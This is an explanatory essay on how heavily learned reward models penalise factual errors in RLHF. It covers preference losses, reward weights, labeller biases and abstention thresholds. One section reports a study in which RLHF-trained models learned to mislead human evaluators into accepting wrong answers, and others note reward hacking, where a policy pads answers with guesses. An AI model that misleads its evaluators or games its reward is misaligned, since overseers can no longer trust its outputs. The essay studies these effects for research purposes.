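# How heavily to penalise factual errors in a learned reward model

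## What a reward model does and what it means to weight an error

A chat assistant begins as a language model trained to predict the next word in ordinary text. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who read them, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as an important tool for deploying recent machine-learning systems. In RLHF, a second model, called the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer (a "completion" in the literature) and returns a score. Training pushes the assistant towards answers that score highly. The reward model learns to score answers from the judgements of labellers, who compare answers or mark the mistakes in them.

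An answer can contain a factual error, but it can also wander off the question, leave out what the reader needed, or be tedious. Someone has to decide how much a factual error lowers the score compared with those other faults, and what that number means depends on the rest of the system.

### From labels to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual pipeline into three phases. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask labellers which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the language model, now called the "policy", using the reward model's scores.

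The second phase rests on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this quantity over all the pairs:

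loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31, with a larger correction, if it scores it one point below. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of this, so a score of 3 has meaning only in comparison with another score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number.

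The labels used in this loss record only which answer the labeller preferred. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than its rival, and may only be "less incorrect". Some labelling interfaces ask how strongly the labeller prefers one answer, on an eight-point scale, but developers still keep only which answer was preferred.

The label also doesn't record why an answer was preferred. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares human critiques with those that reward models write before naming the better answer. In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The human critic preferred the first because the second contained historical inaccuracies. The reward model also picked the first, but its critique called both answers factually correct and praised the first one's structure. The label is the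 same in both cases, even though the model's critique missed the inaccuracies. Gemini 2.5 Pro paired a correct choice with a flawed critique at a rate of 26%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 34%. These are 2025 models, and the exact rates are uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the grading (it matched hand labels on roughly nine in ten of 49 samples).

### From a score to a trained policy

The last phase is a loop. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. Left alone, the policy can drift into text unlike anything the labellers compared, where the scores no longer track quality. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is known as reward hacking. To discourage it, developers have usually charged the policy for drifting from its starting point:

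maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this movement.

Three algorithms come up repeatedly in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Lambert associates with the first ChatGPT, limits how far any one update can shift the policy and uses an additional "value model" to estimate how well an answer is going at each token (a word or piece of a word). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the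 preference pairs with a loss of the same Bradley–Terry form, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Plain DPO therefore has no factuality score to weight, and a developer who wants to penalise errors more heavily has to do it through the choice of pairs.

### One score or several

A reward model trained on overall preferences combines accuracy, relevance and charm into one score. *Lecture 8*, from the course accompanying Lambert's book, describes preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number".

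The alternative is to score each quality separately. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers mark errors in answers that T5-large, a small language model, wrote from Wikipedia passages. Wu and colleagues then trained three reward models on the marks. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 or −1, and the factuality model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, which it learns from pairs with the loss above. Style would need a fourth model, which they did not train.

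Narrower questions seem to produce cleaner signals. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of test pairs, while a model of overall preference managed 57.2%. These figures are not fully comparable, because Wu and colleagues generated the completeness pairs automatically from corrected answers, whereas people compared the answers directly for the preference pairs. The more detailed feedback took workers about six minutes per question, the same as the preference feedback.

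### Claims, precision and detail

One question in that study is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered that Sir Robert Borden was the eighth prime minister, from 1911 to 1920, and that Arthur Meighen was the ninth, from 1920 to 1926.

A claim is one checkable statement of fact, and this answer makes four: Borden's number, Borden's dates, Meighen's number and Meighen's dates. The last is false, because Meighen left office in December 1921 and returned only from June to September 1926. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, which here is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The detail level is the number of supported claims, which is 3. Here, a checker means any automatic system that decides whether the evidence supports a claim.

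Precision and detail can change separately. If the policy drops Meighen's dates, precision rises to 100% and detail stays at 3. If it gives only Borden's dates, precision is still 100% but detail falls to 1. If it replies "I don't know", it abstains, so detail is zero and there are no claims from which to compute precision.

The penalty for an error also depends on how much text is scored at once. The factuality model in Wu and colleagues' system scores whole sentences, so the sentence on Meighen should get −1 even though half of what it states is right.

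### The exchange rate

Once there are several scores, someone has to combine them. Developers have more than one way to do it, but a weighted sum shows the trade most plainly:

reward = w(fact) × factuality + w(rel) × relevance + w(comp) × completeness + w(style) × style

Each w is a weight. Dividing the factuality weight by another weight gives the exchange rate, which is how much of the other quality makes up for one unit of lost factuality. Wu and colleagues used 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 each for relevance and completeness. A sentence that goes from true to false moves from +1 to −1, which lowers the reward by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. A sub-sentence that goes from off-topic to relevant raises it by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Offsetting one false sentence therefore takes 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7, sub-sentences that go from off-topic to relevant.

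Because the reward is summed over every sentence in the answer, these weights can reward the policy for adding a false one. A false but relevant sentence loses 0.5 for the falsehood and gains 0.3 for relevance, a net loss of 0.2. But Wu and colleagues score relevance on sub-sentences, which they split at commas and semicolons. If the false sentence contains a comma, it gains the 0.3 twice and raises the total by 0.1, before completeness and the KL penalty are counted. A true sentence in its place would add 1.1, so the policy still gets more reward for the truth when it can find it. When it can't, it gets more reward for a guess that contains a comma than for leaving the sentence out.

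The effect on a choice between whole answers is easier to see with invented numbers. Take the Canadian question again. A dull answer states that Borden held office until July 1920 and Meighen after him, and stops there. A lively one tells the story of a war leader handing over to his successor, and has Meighen governing until 1926. Let the style scores be 0.4 and 0.9, let relevance and completeness tie, and let the error cost one unit of factuality. With w(style) set to 1, the totals are:

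| w(fact) ÷ w(style) | Dull, no error | Lively, one error | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Lively |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 | Dull |

The winner changes at a weight ratio of 0.5, which is the difference between the two answers' style scores. If the style model spread its scores twice as widely, the winner would change at a ratio of 1, so a ratio of weights can't be interpreted without knowing the scales of the scores.

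### Why a weight needs β

The table shows which answer scores higher. It doesn't show how often the trained policy will write that answer, and for this the KL penalty matters as much as the weight. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that would maximise the objective exactly:

ideal probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls this the "reward-tilted reference", meaning the starting policy with probability shifted towards high-reward answers. A large β barely changes the starting policy, while a small β concentrates the probability on the top-scoring answers.

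Now compare two answers that earn the same reward except that one contains an error costing w. The unknown constant in the formula is the same for both and cancels, which leaves the odds of the flawed answer against the sound one:

ideal odds = starting odds × exp(−w / β)

With the error weight w fixed at 0.5, the factor is exp(−5), or about 0.007, when β = 0.1. It is 0.19 when β = 0.3 and 0.61 when β = 1. If a starting policy gets Meighen's dates wrong nine times for every time it gets them right, then after ideal training it would choose the wrong version 6% of the time with β = 0.1, 63% with β = 0.3 and about 85% with β = 1.

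Since only reward divided by β enters the formula, doubling every weight has exactly the same effect as halving β. A factuality weight of 0.5 therefore shows how strict a training run was only if β is also reported. Wu and colleagues report both. Their β for this task was 0.3, and a false sentence lowers the reward by 1.0 on their scale, so by the formula each error multiplies the odds by about 0.04.

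The formula also shows that a penalty can only reweight answers that already have some probability under the starting policy, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. A policy that almost never abstains at the start will need a very large tilt before it does.

All this describes the optimum, and real training runs stop before they reach it. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which removes any factor common to all of them. Doubling every weight therefore changes nothing under GRPO, so it is no longer equivalent to halving β, but the ratios between weights still matter.

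Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that two recent models, GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, train without a KL penalty. In TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. In theory, β = 0 puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if its lead is small, so crossing the changeover ratio in the table would flip the policy completely. In practice, the length of training and the optimiser's tendency to stay near its starting point soften this effect. These recipes are also only a loose guide to factuality scores, because they rely heavily on rewards that a program can verify, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models.

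### What the labels leave open

After labelling, the developer still has to choose the weight on a factual error relative to the other weights, and a β or some other limit on how hard training applies it. Wu and colleagues held the factuality weight at 0.5, tried values from 0 to 0.5 for the other two, and picked 0.3 for each because this balanced the three rewards and let them all rise during training. This is a sensible way to get a stable run, but it involves no estimate of how much a false sentence harms the reader.

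More accurate labels wouldn't supply that estimate. In the same study, two workers agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, and the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Even if both figures were 100%, the table of dull and lively answers would not change, because it already assumes that every error has been found. A correct label marks the claim that Meighen governed until 1926 as false, but it doesn't determine how much good writing would make up for telling a reader so. A labeller who prefers the lively answer overall has decided that its writing makes up for its errors, usually without stating how much weight each error got, so preference data already contains a weight on errors that nobody deliberately chose.

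## How much factual errors already count in labellers' preferences

A developer can estimate the weight labellers already give to factual errors before setting a new one. Some people give each answer an overall rating, and others mark particular faults in the same answers. A regression then estimates how far each fault lowers the rating. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used this method on 900 answers.

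### The weight in overall ratings

The answers came from four models from 2023 and from the reference texts in three datasets. They covered news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. One group of crowd workers rated each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group, instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained any of ten faults.

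The regression treats the rating as a baseline minus a fixed cost for each fault present. Hosking and colleagues used Lasso, a form of regression that charges for large weights and so pushes weak ones to exactly zero. Hosking and colleagues report these costs:

| Fault in the answer | Points lost on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|
| Refuses a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Ignores the requested format or length | 0.76 |
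| Goes off topic | 0.60 |
| Repeats itself | 0.53 |
| Contains a factual error | 0.35 |
| Misstates something in the request | 0.21 |
| Contradicts itself, is harmful, is ungrammatical, or exceeds a chatbot's scope | 0 |

Going off topic lowered an answer's rating 1.7 times as much as getting a fact wrong. The reward that Wu, Hu and colleagues set by hand did the reverse, penalising a false sentence 1.7 times as much as off-topic text. The units differ (whole answers here, sentences and sub-sentences there), but the reversal is still striking. A developer who fits the weights of separate scores to overall ratings like these will reproduce the raters' low weight on facts.

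The weights are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Judging by the study's error rates, the factuality weight is based on about 54 answers and the refusal weight on about 17. Each mark records only whether an answer has an error, so one wrong date counts the same as five. Some faults also overlap. When Hosking and colleagues dropped relevance from the regression, the penalty for misstating the request rose from 0.21 to 0.48. The penalty for a factual error stayed between 0.32 and 0.40 whichever other fault they left out.

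Lasso also shrinks the weights, especially those of rare faults. In the version used by scikit-learn, a common Python library, a yes/no fault that occurs in a share p of answers loses roughly α / (p(1 − p)) from its weight, where α is the strength of the penalty. Hosking and colleagues set α to 0.01. If they used this version on unscaled marks, undoing the shrinkage one fault at a time gives weights of about 0.5 for factual errors and 1.5 for refusals, and factual errors still come fifth. But a fault found in fewer than 1% of answers would need to lower the rating by more than a point to get any weight, so the zero weight for harmful answers is very weak evidence that raters don't mind them.

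### Errors that labellers miss

A low weight could mean that raters noticed the errors and didn't care much. It could also mean that they never noticed them. A second experiment in the same study points to the latter, at least in part. Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked the faults as before, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers with a factual error:

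| Tone of the answer | Marked by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked errors least often in the authoritative answers, although those answers contained the most. When the answers were generated with no instruction about tone, the crowd workers, who had been asked to look for errors, marked about a fifth as many answers as the researchers did. People who only give an overall rating have less reason to check, so they probably catch even fewer errors.

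Assertive answers also got better ratings (correlation 0.68), and cautious ones got the worst. This may be partly due to refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but it is weak because the two models differ in many other ways and two of the three authors worked at Cohere.

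A bias in the opposite direction inflates the regression's estimate of how much factual errors lower workers' preference for an answer. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer to a different question. Workers marked more factual errors in these answers, though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question. They seem to have disliked the answer first and then found fault with its facts, so some of the marked errors are a result of that dislike.

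### Accuracy against length

Regression on ordinary answers can't fully separate errors from the other faults that accompany them. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, instead had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected them by hand. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained factual errors while others imitated a learner's English. One answer with major errors, to a question about how to deal with stress, recommends ten cups of coffee a day and at least five hours of Netflix.

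Judges then chose between pairs of versions. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Elo rests on the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model in different units, so multiplying an Elo difference by 0.00576 gives a reward-model score gap. Subtracting each flawed version's rating from that of the correct 100-word version gives the cost of each flaw in Elo points:

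| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 |

For crowd workers, halving the length lowered the score almost twice as much as three major errors did (0.70 against 0.38). For experts, it lowered the score half as much as the errors did. Hiring experts instead of crowd workers would therefore change the weight of length relative to factual errors by a factor of nearly four. This factor is approximate because the experts judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons and saw some versions as few as 28 times. Each expert had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but no special knowledge of the topics.

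When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers separately about accuracy, the correct 50-word answers got a rating of 963 and those with major errors got 955. The workers barely told the two apart even on this question, so they can't have seen the errors and forgiven them.

Overall, GPT-4 rated 100-word answers with several minor errors above correct 50-word ones, by 1206 to 1096. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the correct answers higher, by 1158 to 993. Its written explanations show that it sometimes detected the errors in the longer answer and chose it anyway. A separate factuality score would therefore recover information missing from GPT-4's overall preference, but it would recover very little from the crowd workers.

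In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings rose with length only until the answers began to repeat themselves. Both studies are from 2023, and the language models that now often stand in for human labellers are much stronger than they were then, but presentation can still sway them. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tests language models as judges of scientific ideas by rewriting the same idea in different styles, and finds that the style biases their evaluations. The test concerns research proposals and does not measure how much the judges penalise a factual error, but it is a reason to include style in any measurement of AI-written preference labels.

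### Instructions change the weight

How much a factual error counts also depends on what the developer asks labellers to do. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, some workers marked faults from a list before giving an overall score. Their scores tracked almost every type of fault more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. Asking labellers to check the facts before they choose should therefore increase the penalty for an error, even if the weights in the reward stay the same.

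*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they compared answers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Even then, they could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. The reward model learned from the helpfulness-first comparisons, so it probably gave truth less weight than OpenAI did in the final evaluation.

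### Why comparisons don't record how bad an error is

Suppose that labellers notice every error and follow their instructions perfectly. The comparisons still don't contain the harm an error does. If a share p of labellers prefers the sound answer, the Bradley–Terry formula, solved for the gap, gives:

score gap = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap between the two responses' reward scores is 1.0 when 73% of labellers agree on which is better, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. When all labellers agree, no finite gap fits, so the gap the reward model learns depends on when training stops and on anything else that keeps its scores small.

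The learned penalty therefore measures how consistently labellers reject an error. If 99% of labellers reject an answer that calls Milan the capital of Italy, and 60% reject one that doubles the safe dose of a drug, the reward model learns a penalty of 4.6 for the first error and 0.4 for the second. The dosing error is more dangerous but gets less than a tenth of the penalty because it is harder to recognise.

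Asking labellers how much better one answer is would capture part of what plain choices leave out. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares training on plain choices with training on these "cardinal" ratings, and finds that people preferred the models trained on ratings. It suggests studying other ways to elicit strength of preference, such as asking how much of a fixed budget people would pay for the better answer. For factual errors, this helps only if the labeller notices the error, such as a wrong dose, and knows how much it could harm the reader.

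Missed errors shrink the penalty quickly. Suppose two answers differ only in one error, and labellers who notice it reject the flawed answer 95% of the time. If everyone notices, the gap is 2.9. If half notice and the rest choose at random, the preference for the sound answer is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

and the gap falls to 0.97. With β = 1, ideal training on the first gap would divide the odds of the flawed answer by 19, and on the second by only 2.6.

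But people who miss an error may not choose at random. If the answer with the error is also livelier or more confident, most of them will prefer it. The last column below assumes that 70% do.

| Labellers who notice the error | Score gap if the rest choose at random | Score gap if 70% of the rest prefer the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 75% | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.51 |
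| 25% | 0.46 | −0.15 |

In the bottom right cell, the reward model learns to score the answer with the error higher, even though nearly every labeller who noticed the error rejected that answer. More labels of the same kind would only reinforce this.

### What happens when training exploits missed errors

If a reward model gives little penalty to errors that people miss, training might produce answers whose errors are harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choice. One version learned from a reward model trained on general chat preferences, and another from a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments. In a third experiment, they trained a different model to write programs and rewarded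 it for passing the two simplest tests.

People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialised one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

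Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard, innocuous training. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and traced much of the effect to what they regard as major bugs. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 before they reached the policy, so the policy usually couldn't find the answer. The reward models received no passage during training, so they could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

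Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer policy that could read the whole passage and reasoned before answering. They also gave the reward model the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in the original experiment. When they restored the cuts to the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore matters a great deal but may not fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments.

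In reply, Wen and colleagues defended the set-up as realistic. They argued that many training pipelines cut long texts, and that hiding the passage imitated a judge with no time to check it. Hiding it completely is too severe for most purposes, because even a hurried reader can look up some claims. In the terms of the table above, a reward model without the passage is equivalent to a labeller who never notices an error, so it will reward accuracy only where false arguments happen to sound worse.

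The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Its human judgements are more useful. Even before reinforcement learning, evaluators who had the passage and a bonus for being right accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers, so the 50% in the missed-error calculation is not an extreme assumption for hard questions under time pressure.

### Running the regression on other data

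A developer with labelled comparisons can measure the implied weight directly. For each pair, someone with enough time and access to evidence counts the false claims, off-topic passages and missing points in both answers. (An automatic checker is cheaper, but its own mistakes will distort the estimate.) The developer also records length and formatting, and then fits a logistic regression to the labellers' choices:

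log-odds that A wins = a + b(false) × extra false claims in A + b(off) × extra off-topic passages in A + b(length) × log₂(words in A / words in B) + …

The constant a accounts for any tendency to prefer the answer shown first. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 favoured the first answer and their experts the second. Each b is a difference in score, in the same units as a Bradley–Terry reward model, and the ratio of two of them is the rate at which labellers trade one feature for the other.

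Suppose the fit gives −0.4 for a false claim, −0.8 for an off-topic passage and +0.7 for each doubling of length. One off-topic passage then lowers the score as much as two false claims. An answer that is twice as long as its rival and contains one extra false claim scores 0.3 higher, and labellers should choose it 57% of the time. With two extra false claims, it scores 0.1 lower. Doubling the length therefore offsets 1.75 false claims. If a developer finds a figure like that, training strongly rewards the policy for padding its answers with guesses.

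Pairs in which both answers are equally accurate contribute almost nothing to the factuality estimate, so the sample needs plenty of pairs whose answers differ in accuracy. Refitting the regression on random resamples of the prompts shows how uncertain each b is. The developer can also replace the labellers' choices with the difference between the reward model's two scores and fit an ordinary linear regression. This gives the weight the reward model learned, which may differ from the labellers' own.

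The regression can't distinguish errors that labellers missed from errors they noticed but forgave. Suppose again that half the labellers notice an error and 95% of those reject the answer, while the rest choose at random. Now suppose that all of them notice it, but 27.5% prefer the flawed answer anyway because it is better written. In both cases, labellers choose the sound answer 72.5% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.97.

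To tell these cases apart, the developer can highlight the errors for a random half of the labellers before they choose. If that half's preference for the sound answer rises to 95%, labellers had been missing the errors, and if it stays near 72.5%, they had been forgiving them. The effect of the fault list on Hosking and colleagues' raters suggests that highlighting may also make errors seem more important than they would to an ordinary reader, so a rise will somewhat overstate how many errors people missed.

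When labellers missed the errors, a heavier penalty corrects the reward to match the judgement they would have made if they had noticed. But if they saw the errors and preferred the answer anyway, a heavier penalty overrules them, so the developer needs a reason other than their preferences, such as an estimate of how much the error will harm someone who relies on the answer.

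## Working out a penalty from what an error costs

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant when a museum closes. A right answer saves her two minutes of searching, and a wrong one makes her waste thirty minutes on a trip across town. If the assistant says it doesn't know, she looks up the hours herself, as she would have done without it. The wrong answer wastes fifteen times as much time as the right one saves, so a reward that reflects her interests would be 1 for the right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −15 for the wrong one.

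The 15 is the error penalty, λ. It measures both outcomes against silence:

λ = (value of silence − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a right answer − value of silence)

If half the time she would notice the mistake before leaving home, the average loss falls to fifteen minutes and λ falls to 7.5. These figures include only the reader's losses, and a developer may have reason to include other people's too.

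### The threshold rule

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. Answering earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which is the same as p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The last three columns below give the average reward for answering at three levels of confidence.

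| λ | Threshold | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A rough estimate of the cost is often good enough. Doubling λ from 7.5 to 15 in the museum example only raises the threshold from 88% to 94%. Working out a penalty from a threshold needs more care, because λ = t / (1 − t) rises steeply as the threshold t approaches 100%. A threshold of 95% needs a penalty of 19, and one of 99% needs a penalty of 99.

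### From character recognition to language models

The rule is much older than chat assistants. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated the reading of badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The best system minimises expected risk, given weights that measure the consequences of its decisions. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes when the machine should reject a character instead of guessing. It should do so whenever the probability of its best guess falls below a fixed level, which depends on the relative costs of errors and rejections. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a rejection and −λ for an error, that level is λ / (1 + λ). Chow called the weights "preassigned", and they still have to be chosen in advance, because the theory turns costs into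 a threshold but doesn't supply the costs.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint by Adam Kalai and co-authors, applies the rule to tests of language models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". That amounts to λ = 0, so a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know", however unlikely it is to be right. The preprint proposes adding a sentence to each question that states the threshold and the penalty. Its examples are thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The penalty of 2 is a slip, since the preprint's formula gives 3 for a 75% threshold, and a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed successor by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues in *Nature*, uses 3.

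Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept thresholds that may be "somewhat arbitrary or even random", so long as the question states them. This works for a test, but they acknowledge that people who use an assistant rarely specify a threshold, so the developer still has to put some number into the reward. OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour doesn't supply that number. According to Kalai and colleagues, it ranks a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, and any positive λ satisfies that ranking.

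They also describe a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A rational test-taker makes the same choices under either scheme. In training with a KL penalty, however, the scheme with an error penalty has a stronger effect because it spreads the rewards 1 + λ times as widely, which is the same as dividing β by 1 + λ.

Suppose a policy gets 70% of a set of questions right but can't distinguish those from the ones it gets wrong, and it starts out answering 90% of the time. With λ = 3, it should abstain on all of them. But with β = 0.3, ideal training still leaves it answering 82% of the time under the error penalty and 88% under the abstention reward. GRPO removes the difference between the schemes by rescaling rewards.

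Real training can miss the threshold by much more, in either direction. Kalai and colleagues found four frontier models overconfident at penalties of 3 and 9. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows conditions under which a policy drifts towards refusing everything.

Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Similarly, if an assistant's confidence is reliable on capital cities but not on minor painters, a single threshold will make it too cautious on one topic or too bold on the other.

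### From one answer to many claims

A long answer contains many claims, and the policy can include or omit each one. If a true claim is worth v to the reader and a false one costs c, including the claim pays when

p × v > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (v + c)

This is the same rule with λ = c / v. The claims don't have to be independent, because expected rewards add up even when errors occur together. But the rule does assume that the costs of separate errors add up. If an assistant confuses two people with the same name and gives ten facts about the wrong one, adding the costs counts ten errors, although the reader has suffered one misunderstanding.

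Scoring a whole answer as right or wrong gives very different results from scoring each claim separately. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though it adds that degrees of error would be natural for something like a biography. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. With λ = 3, an answer-level reward therefore favours silence over answering. If each claim is scored separately with the same λ, it earns 0.8 on average, and the whole answer earns 8.

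Most rewards of this kind give every true claim the same value, but readers value some claims more than others. Suppose the penalty for any false claim is 3. If the claim that settles the question is worth 5, the answer should include it whenever it is more than 38% likely to be true. A side detail worth 0.2 has to be more than 94% likely. A reward that values both at 1 sets both thresholds at 75%, so the policy will withhold the central claim when it is 60% sure and add side details when it is 80% sure. A false side detail probably also does less harm, which would lower its threshold somewhat. Even so, a developer needs to estimate the value of true claims as well as the harm from false ones.

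Other terms in the reward move the threshold too. Suppose that a claim earns a bonus b for relevance or length whether or not it is true. Including it then pays when

p > (λ − b) / (1 + λ)

In the reward that Wu, Hu and colleagues used, a false sentence loses as much as a true one earns, which on its own would mean λ = 1 and a threshold of 50%. But each relevant sub-sentence also earns 0.6 of that amount. This lowers the threshold to 20% for a sentence with one relevant sub-sentence, and adding a second after a comma takes it below zero. Raising the threshold to 75% for a sentence with one relevant sub-sentence would require a λ of 5.4. A penalty based on the cost of an error therefore gives the intended threshold only if the developer also allows for everything else that a false claim can earn.

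### Hedged and vague answers

An assistant doesn't have to choose between a flat assertion and silence. In a talk at Berkeley in 2023, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman set out a reward with five outcomes:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.5 |
| Uninformative | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −2 |
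| Confident and wrong | −4 |

Schulman also pointed out that rankings don't show how much better one answer is than another, so someone has to write these numbers down.

With these numbers, hedging is never the best choice. Because λ is 4, a confident answer beats silence only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. A hedged answer gains or loses half as much as a confident one, so its average reward is always half as large. Confidence therefore earns more than hedging above 80%, while below that both lose reward on average and silence is best.

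For hedging to pay, it has to reduce the cost of an error by a larger factor than it reduces the value of a right answer. Let a hedged answer earn a when right and lose b when wrong. It is the best choice when p lies between

b / (a + b) and (λ − b) / (λ − b + 1 − a)

and this range exists only if b is less than λ × a. With Schulman's other numbers unchanged, cutting the loss for a hedged error from 2 to 0.5 makes hedging best between 50% and 87.5%.

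The museum example suggests that a and b should depend on how readers respond to hedges. If "I think it closes at six, but check" makes the visitor check, a wrong answer does her almost no harm, and a right one saves her less time than a plain answer would. If she ignores the warning, she loses the full thirty minutes, and the penalty for the hedged error shouldn't be reduced. A developer who reduces the penalty for hedged errors without knowing how readers respond may train a policy that puts "I think" before every guess.

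Vagueness is another way to reduce risk, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists omitting details among the ways to signal uncertainty. Suppose a false claim loses 3 points and a policy assigns 70% probability to the exact year a prime minister left office. If the right year earns 1 point, stating the year loses 0.2 points on average. If the policy assigns 99% probability to the decade, and the right decade earns 0.4 points, stating the decade earns about 0.37 points on average. A reward that gave every true claim the same value would score the vague claim even higher, because it wouldn't account for how little the reader learns from it.

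### How bad the error is

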